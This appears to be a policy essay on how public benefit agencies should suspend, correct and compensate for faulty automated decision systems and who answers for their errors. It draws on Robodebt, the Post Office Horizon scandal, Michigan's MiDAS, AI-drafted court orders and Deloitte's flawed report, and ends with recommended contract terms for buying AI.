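The office's first duty is to suspend the system when there is good evidence of a fault, under a rule written before launch. The trigger might be a failed rerun, a re-review that found too many errors, or several complaints about the same mistake. Returning to the previous version is easy, so the office can tolerate some false alarms. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, staff may have to take over, which would require about 18 people at 20 minutes a claim. If the office can't find that many people and the fault affects only refusals, it could let the system continue making awards while holding back its refusals.

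A tribunal ruling against the method, rather than the facts of one case, should also trigger a duty for the office to appeal promptly or stop using the method. Such a rule could have ended Robodebt years earlier. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations concern this problem, including one for a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to the department's attention. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* also lists a new legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review.

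The office must then search for every similar case, whether or not the person complained. Suppose the update made the system ignore the second page of medical reports, and 8,000 of the year's 100,000 claims included a second page. Deciding these claims again would take about 2,700 hours. If the office had found the fault after ten days, it would have had to decide only 320 claims again, which would take about 107 hours. The office can find the affected claims only if the decision records show which version of the system handled each claim and what text the system received.

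The search can easily be too narrow, so the office should re-review perhaps 300 of the other 92,000 claims. If none shows the fault, the fault probably affected fewer than about 920 of them. The search should also cover other uses of the same system. In Michigan, a state lawyer disclosed at a court hearing that MiDAS had also reassessed claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

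Other institutions may have relied on the faulty output too. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and in July 2026 critics were still complaining about its slow review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

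If the search finds a wrong decision, the office should reopen it without waiting for an application, because the people who have suffered most may be the least able to apply. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 174 people hadn't answered government letters about whether their convictions should stand. A lawyer for claimants suggested that trauma, fear and mistrust left many unable to deal with the letters.

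Reopening could also reveal that some people received too much. The office can correct their future payments, but it should generally let them keep what they received through its own mistake. People who feared new debts would have good reason to avoid the letters.

A bulk review also needs a rule for cases where evidence is missing. In 72% of the reversals among Michigan's staff-assisted cases, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. It reversed these fraud findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud, but it is fair for an agency to bear the consequences of accusing people without adequate evidence.

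The office then has to repay the arrears with interest and offer compensation for further losses, such as an eviction. It could use the formula that NS&I, the UK's state-owned savings provider, recently adopted after failing to trace all the accounts of customers who had died. LBC's *NS&I says more than £3m paid to estates so far* reports that NS&I is paying the customers' estates the missing savings plus either the interest accrued since the error or the Bank of England base rate plus one percentage point, whichever is higher. Estates can also ask it to cover legal or administrative fees that resulted from the error.

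Assessing each person's further losses takes time, so a fixed payment can help. Horizon claimants in two of the schemes can accept £75,000 instead of a full assessment. Fixed offers still took an average of 143 days to arrive, against a target of 30, while full assessments took 450. Some people also accept too little when they are desperate for money. The government plans to open an independent review in November 2026 for people who believe their claim was worth more than the fixed payment they received.

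An institution that denied a fault may be a poor choice to run the compensation scheme for it. The chairman of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry criticised the Post Office and its advisers for being needlessly adversarial about offers. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) recommends a permanent public body to run redress for people wronged by any public body. Such a body would at least spare each new group of victims the wait while officials design another scheme. The report also recommends state-funded legal advice for people choosing between a fixed sum and an assessment, and a public definition of "full and fair" compensation.

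The office should publish how long it takes to correct an error, measured from the first credible warning until the last affected person receives their money. If it started counting only when it admitted the error, the figure would leave out any years spent in denial. It should also publish how many people are still waiting, because an average of finished cases doesn't include them.

The NS&I case shows why progress figures matter as well as a target date: they let anyone check whether the work is on pace. NS&I told the Treasury about its problem in December 2025, fixed the process for new claims in January and started writing to estates in late May. It expects to finish in the first half of 2027. IBTimes UK's *NS&I Owes 30,300 Families £181.9M After Error* reports that NS&I had written to 795 of up to 15,600 estates by October 23, 2026. That is about 37 a week, and it would need to average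 about 415 a week to contact the rest by the end of June. The pace may well improve once its tracing process is working.

NS&I's estimate of the total value has also fallen from £476 million to no more than £181.9 million. An agency should still publish an early estimate and label it provisional, because people need to know they might be affected.

### Whether a court should void the decisions or send them back

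If claimants proved in court that the update was faulty, the judge could void every decision the office had made with that version. The court then wouldn't have to work out whom the fault had affected. But the ruling would also void tens of thousands of correct awards, and voiding a refusal wouldn't by itself pay anybody, so the woman with the back injury would still have no benefit.

The alternative is to leave the decisions in force and order the office to reconsider some of them. US courts reviewing an agency action often weigh the seriousness of the defect against the disruption that voiding the action would cause, a test from *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993). Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have been able to delay an order quashing a decision or limit the order's retroactive effect.

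A court should void all the decisions if the fault undermines every one of them. Robodebt is a clear example, because income averaging alone gave the government no lawful basis for a debt, even if a particular person did owe something. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, without recalculating what each person owed. For the faulty update, it makes more sense to send back only the refusals among the 8,000 claims that had a second page and let the awards stand.

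Voiding a debt or penalty protects the person immediately, and the agency can start again if it finds proper evidence. A refused applicant, however, still needs a new decision, which can take months or years, as it does at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The court should therefore set a deadline for that decision and order provisional payments if the agency misses it.

Criminal convictions are harder to undo in bulk because courts normally review them individually. In 2024 the UK Parliament took the unusual step of quashing a class of Horizon convictions by statute, and officials have since identified 611 convictions covered by the law. Some of the people convicted may have been guilty, but Parliament accepted that risk to avoid making hundreds of innocent people wait for separate appeals.

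A class action can help people who never appealed, but it may exclude others for reasons unrelated to their innocence. Michigan's $20 million settlement was open only to people from whom the state first took money on or after a certain date (Michigan Public, 2022). A court that orders bulk correction should define the group by the error, so that people with the same wrong decision get the same remedy.

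## Deciding who answers for an error

A court can order the office to pay the woman with the back injury without settling who should answer for the mistake. An official signed her refusal, but the scanning software had already misread 20 metres as 200. A supplier sold that software, a team in the office connected it to the model, the head of the agency approved the whole system, and an auditor may have passed it. Each of them could plausibly blame another.

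### Explaining, repairing and bearing a penalty

Answering for an error can mean explaining it, putting it right or bearing a penalty for it. One person can rarely do all three. The official can say which documents she opened before she signed, but she can't repair a scanner or search thousands of other files for the same fault.

| | Explain | Repair | Bear a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official who signs | What she checked and why she agreed | Correct the case, or report it if she lacks the power | Only for something she could have caught |
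| Head of the agency | Why the agency adopted the system and accepted its error rate | Suspend the system, and pay for the search and the arrears | For ignoring warnings or launching without tests |
| Team that runs the system | Which version and inputs produced the result | Fix the fault and find similar cases | For skipping tests or hiding their results |
| Supplier | What it changed and which faults it knew about | Correct the product and help with reruns | Refunds, damages, loss of future contracts |
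| Auditor | What the audit covered and what it left out | Correct the report and test again | Loss of fees or appointment, if the work was careless |

The claimant should get her explanation and her money from the agency, whoever caused the fault. She has no contract with the supplier and can't tell a scanning fault from a fault in the model. The agency can recover its costs from the supplier afterwards. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, also wants enforceable accountability to cover a vendor's AI as well as an agency's own.

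The agency should name the people responsible for these duties before launch, and they must be close enough to the system to act. A claimant gains little from knowing that the president is ultimately responsible for a scanner. This holds even if Caputo is right that *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling that ended Congress's power to shield expert agencies' leaders from dismissal by the president, makes it easier to see who is responsible for what government does.

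### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly answer for certain AI errors. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. In slightly simplified form, his argument runs:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it acquired from data, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control everything it does.
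3. So for some of the harm it causes, it is unfair to hold the maker or the operator responsible.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
5. So for some harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

The second premise is convincing only for single decisions. Nobody at the benefit office could have predicted which claims a model with a 6% error rate would get wrong. But the office had measured that rate, so it knew before launch that about 6,000 people a year would get a wrong decision. It also decided how closely to monitor the system and how quickly to correct it. That is enough control to make the office answerable, even if it wasn't to blame for choosing a system that made fewer errors than its staff.

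The conclusion also depends on treating responsibility as blame. The law has long separated the two. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. In many countries, the maker of a defective product has to pay even if nobody proves it was careless. Similarly, an agency can owe an explanation and a remedy for every wrong decision, even if no individual was at fault.

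One objection is that this is too easy on individuals. Taxpayers fund whatever the agency pays, and the manager who ignored a warning may lose nothing. People who have been seriously wronged also often want somebody to admit it. These are good reasons to keep personal penalties for personal faults, such as misleading an investigation, as a deputy secretary did over Robodebt. They don't require blaming someone for every error. If a well-tested system gets a claim wrong and the office promptly corrects it, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as when a careful official misreads a difficult file.

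### The moral crumple zone

The greater danger may be that the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human, who had little control over what happened, can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it.

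One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but someone else had designed the panel that misled them.

Blame is harder to assign in a more recent case. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But federal investigators also faulted Uber's safety culture and its weak supervision of drivers, and the software wasn't designed to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

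A benefit office could easily create a crumple zone through its staffing. Suppose it assigns five officials, each working seven and a half hours, to review 400 recommendations a day. They have less than six minutes per file, although a proper review takes 20. Whoever approves the refusal based on 200 metres has broken the rule that reviewers must read the medical evidence, but the head of the agency made the rule impossible to follow.

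Before penalising a reviewer, the office should establish whether she had the original letter, enough time to read it and the power to disagree. It can also put a file with a similar error into her colleagues' normal workload. If 15 out of 20 miss it, the fault probably lies in how the office has set up the job. If only one does, the fault is more likely to be the reviewer's.

### Whether human deciders are held to account

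The disciplinary records of judges give only limited support to the belief that human deciders face consequences.

In the year to September 30, 2025, people filed 1,857 complaints against US federal judges, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Complaints* (2025). Chief judges sent three complaints to a special committee, the step that opens a full investigation. No complaint ended in a censure, reprimand or suspension that year. Complainants can ask for a review, and all 644 reviews that reached a decision upheld the chief judge.

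Other systems discipline more judges, but still a small share of those complained about. England and Wales, with about 20,000 office-holders, had 3,279 complaints in 2024–25, and 89 investigations led to disciplinary action, according to *Judicial Conduct Investigations Office* (Lammy, 2026). *Judicial complaints hit record in NY* (2026) reports that New York State received 3,363 complaints in 2025, and that investigations led to 28 resignations and seven public censures. In California, an independent board of judges, lawyers and members of the public closed 1,683 complaints without an inquiry in 2025 and another 69 after one, and publicly censured three judges, according to the California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Active & Former Judges*.

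Most complaints come from people who lost a case, which is not a ground for complaint, so these figures don't show that the bodies ignore misconduct. In the federal figures, one reason given for 1,454 dismissals was that the complaint concerned the merits of a ruling. Fix the Court campaigns for more oversight of judges, but even its *How Common Is It for Special Committee Members to Not Be Identified* (2026) describes 95–99% of complaints as frivolous or outside the rules. *Complaints against judges cited decisions, alleged bias* (So, 2026) reports that Canada's judicial council dismissed over 900 of more than 1,000 complaints in 2025.

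But some misconduct probably never reaches these bodies. Only two of the federal complainants were court employees, although employees see far more of a judge's behaviour than litigants do. Above the Law's *Just 2 Federal Law Clerks Filed Complaints Against Judges Last Year* (2026), an advocacy piece, describes a clerk who withdrew a complaint under pressure after officials told him the judge was resigning anyway.

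More important for AI, judges are disciplined for their conduct, which can include delay, but not for honest mistakes. The remedy for a wrong judgment is an appeal. An English High Court judge received a formal warning for late judgments in two cases, one of which took 11 months, according to Legal Futures' *Formal warning for High Court judge over judgment delays*.

Lawsuits don't fill the gap either. US judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. In *Stump v. Sparkman*, this immunity barred a woman's suit against a judge. Judges' rulings can still be appealed, and judges can still be impeached or criminally prosecuted. In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), the Supreme Court extended absolute immunity to federal agency officials who decide cases much as judges do. Most other officials have *qualified immunity*,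 so they pay damages only if they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about.

Benefit claimants can have even less recourse. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), three people won back disability benefits that had been wrongly stopped, then sued officials for the hardship they had suffered in the meantime. The Supreme Court held that they could not claim damages from the officials under the Constitution, because Congress had provided other remedies but not this one.

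Immunity is usually justified by the concern that judges would decide timidly if they feared a lawsuit from the loser of every case. But *Butz* also relied on the safeguards around such decisions, including the chance to correct errors on appeal. People who decide cases are spared personal penalties partly because others can read their reasons and overturn their rulings.

Nobody is usually punished for a judge's honest errors, so it would be a double standard to reject an AI system because nobody will be punished for its own. But an agency that wants the same tolerance for its system has to provide the safeguards that come with it, namely reasons, a record and a working appeal. Nevada's labour department says that referees have full accountability for rulings an AI tool helped to write. This probably means that they must defend the rulings and could lose their jobs, since officials who hear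 cases rarely have to pay damages.

### Two court orders and a consultant's report

Three failures in 2025 show how the duties fell in practice. In two of them, US federal judges withdrew orders containing AI-generated errors.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case on June 30, 2025. Defence lawyers wrote to him on July 22 that the opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, according to Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on July 20 that named parties who weren't in the case and cited declarations by four people with no connection to it, as MeriTalk reports. He replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

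Neither judge publicly confirmed that AI was involved until Grassley wrote to them in October. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against an unwritten policy of his chambers. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Each said that staff had filed an early draft without the normal review. Neals now has a written AI policy, and Wingate requires a second clerk to check every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases.

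Both letters mention action against the junior person but none against the judge, although both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). This only partly resembles a crumple zone. The intern chose to use ChatGPT against the rules and can fairly answer for that, but letting an unreviewed draft reach the public record was a failure of the judge's procedures. Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept, because two years earlier a New York judge had fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases invented by ChatGPT.

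The third failure involved the consultancy Deloitte, in effect working as an auditor. Australia's employment department had hired it to check whether the computer system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations worked as intended. Deloitte's July 2025 report cited books and articles that don't exist and contained errors in its summary of the test case that ended Robodebt. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, alerted the media, according to Newsday.

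Deloitte's explanation changed. On September 2, Deloitte (2025) told the finance department that staff had used AI to shorten the case summary and format the citations, and had reviewed the output in line with company policy but missed some errors. It also said it had told the employment department the cause of the errors. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement. In October, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology that staff had not followed appropriate review processes.

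Deloitte corrected the report and repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract. The partner in charge is leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. In December 2025 the finance department was still reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, as Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports.

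| | Neals's opinion | Wingate's order | Deloitte's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who found the errors | Defence lawyers | The defendants | An outside academic |
| Who explained | The judge, after a senator asked | The judge, after a senator asked | Deloitte, after a journalist asked |
| Who repaired | The judge, who withdrew it after about three weeks | The judge, who replaced it after three days | Deloitte, which sent a corrected version after 12 weeks |
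| Who bore a penalty | The intern (details undisclosed) | The law clerk (details undisclosed) | Deloitte, through the refund, and the partner |

Outsiders were able to find the errors in all three cases because the documents were public and cited sources that anyone could look up. A claimant's refusal letter is private, so a similar error in it might go unnoticed.

### What the contract should say

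The employment department could ask for its final instalment back because payment depended on a report of professional quality. If a public body buys AI without such terms, its supplier may owe it very little.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four US agencies and found some basic problems, though the sample wasn't random and so can't show how common they are. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which searches images for potential military targets, began without clear requirements, and officials couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The disaster agency FEMA couldn't share one system's damage assessments with state governments because it hadn't secured the rights to the data. For another system, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract but then couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

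A contract for a system that affects people's benefits should include at least these terms:

| Term | What it should require |
| --- | --- |
| Audit access | The agency and its auditors may run their own cases on the exact version in use, with test files the supplier hasn't seen, and publish the results |
| Notice of changes | Written notice before any change to the model, its filters or its features, with time to test, and access to the old version until then |
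| Data return | The agency controls its inputs, outputs and logs, may share them with tribunals and auditors, and gets them back in a usable form when the contract ends |
| Incident reports | The supplier reports any fault that could change a decision within a fixed time, including faults that other customers found |
| Liability | The supplier pays for searches, corrections and compensation when it caused the fault, and the agency withholds part of the fee until the system passes its tests |

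The notice should cover new features because suppliers sometimes add AI that nobody requested. In one purchase that GAO examined, a vendor added a chatbot to building maintenance software.

Rules for reporting incidents should leave little to the supplier's judgment. Australian government contracts have had a clause on reporting "significant events" since May 2023, according to the Australian Department of Finance. In its September letter, Deloitte said it did not think its faulty report or the press coverage could have the kind of material adverse effect the clause describes. A rule such as "report any output that cites a source that does not exist" would have left less room for dispute.

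Liability is probably the hardest term to negotiate, because software suppliers often limit what they owe to about a year's fees. Suppose the benefit office's faulty update goes unnoticed for a year and wrongly refuses 3,000 people. The office owed them the $22.5 million in arrears anyway, so the supplier shouldn't have to pay it. But searching the 8,000 claims at risk would cost about $133,000 in staff time, and compensation averaging $2,000 a person would cost $6 million. If the contract capped liability at an annual fee of $500,000, the supplier would cover about 8% of these costs and taxpayers the rest.

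Making the supplier pay the full cost would be unfair if the office could have prevented the harm. A sensible division is that the supplier pays if it changed the model without notice or hid a known fault, and the office pays if it received notice and didn't run its tests. If both were careless, they can share the cost, as long as their dispute doesn't delay payment to the claimants.

A small agency may have no power to negotiate any of this with a large supplier. Officials at all the agencies GAO consulted said it would help to have vetted contract terms they could copy. Yet none of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs recorded no lessons when it dropped a suicide-prevention tool that wasn't worth its extra cost, although the department had several similar purchases. All four agencies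 have agreed to start collecting such lessons, including contract clauses that worked, for a shared government library.
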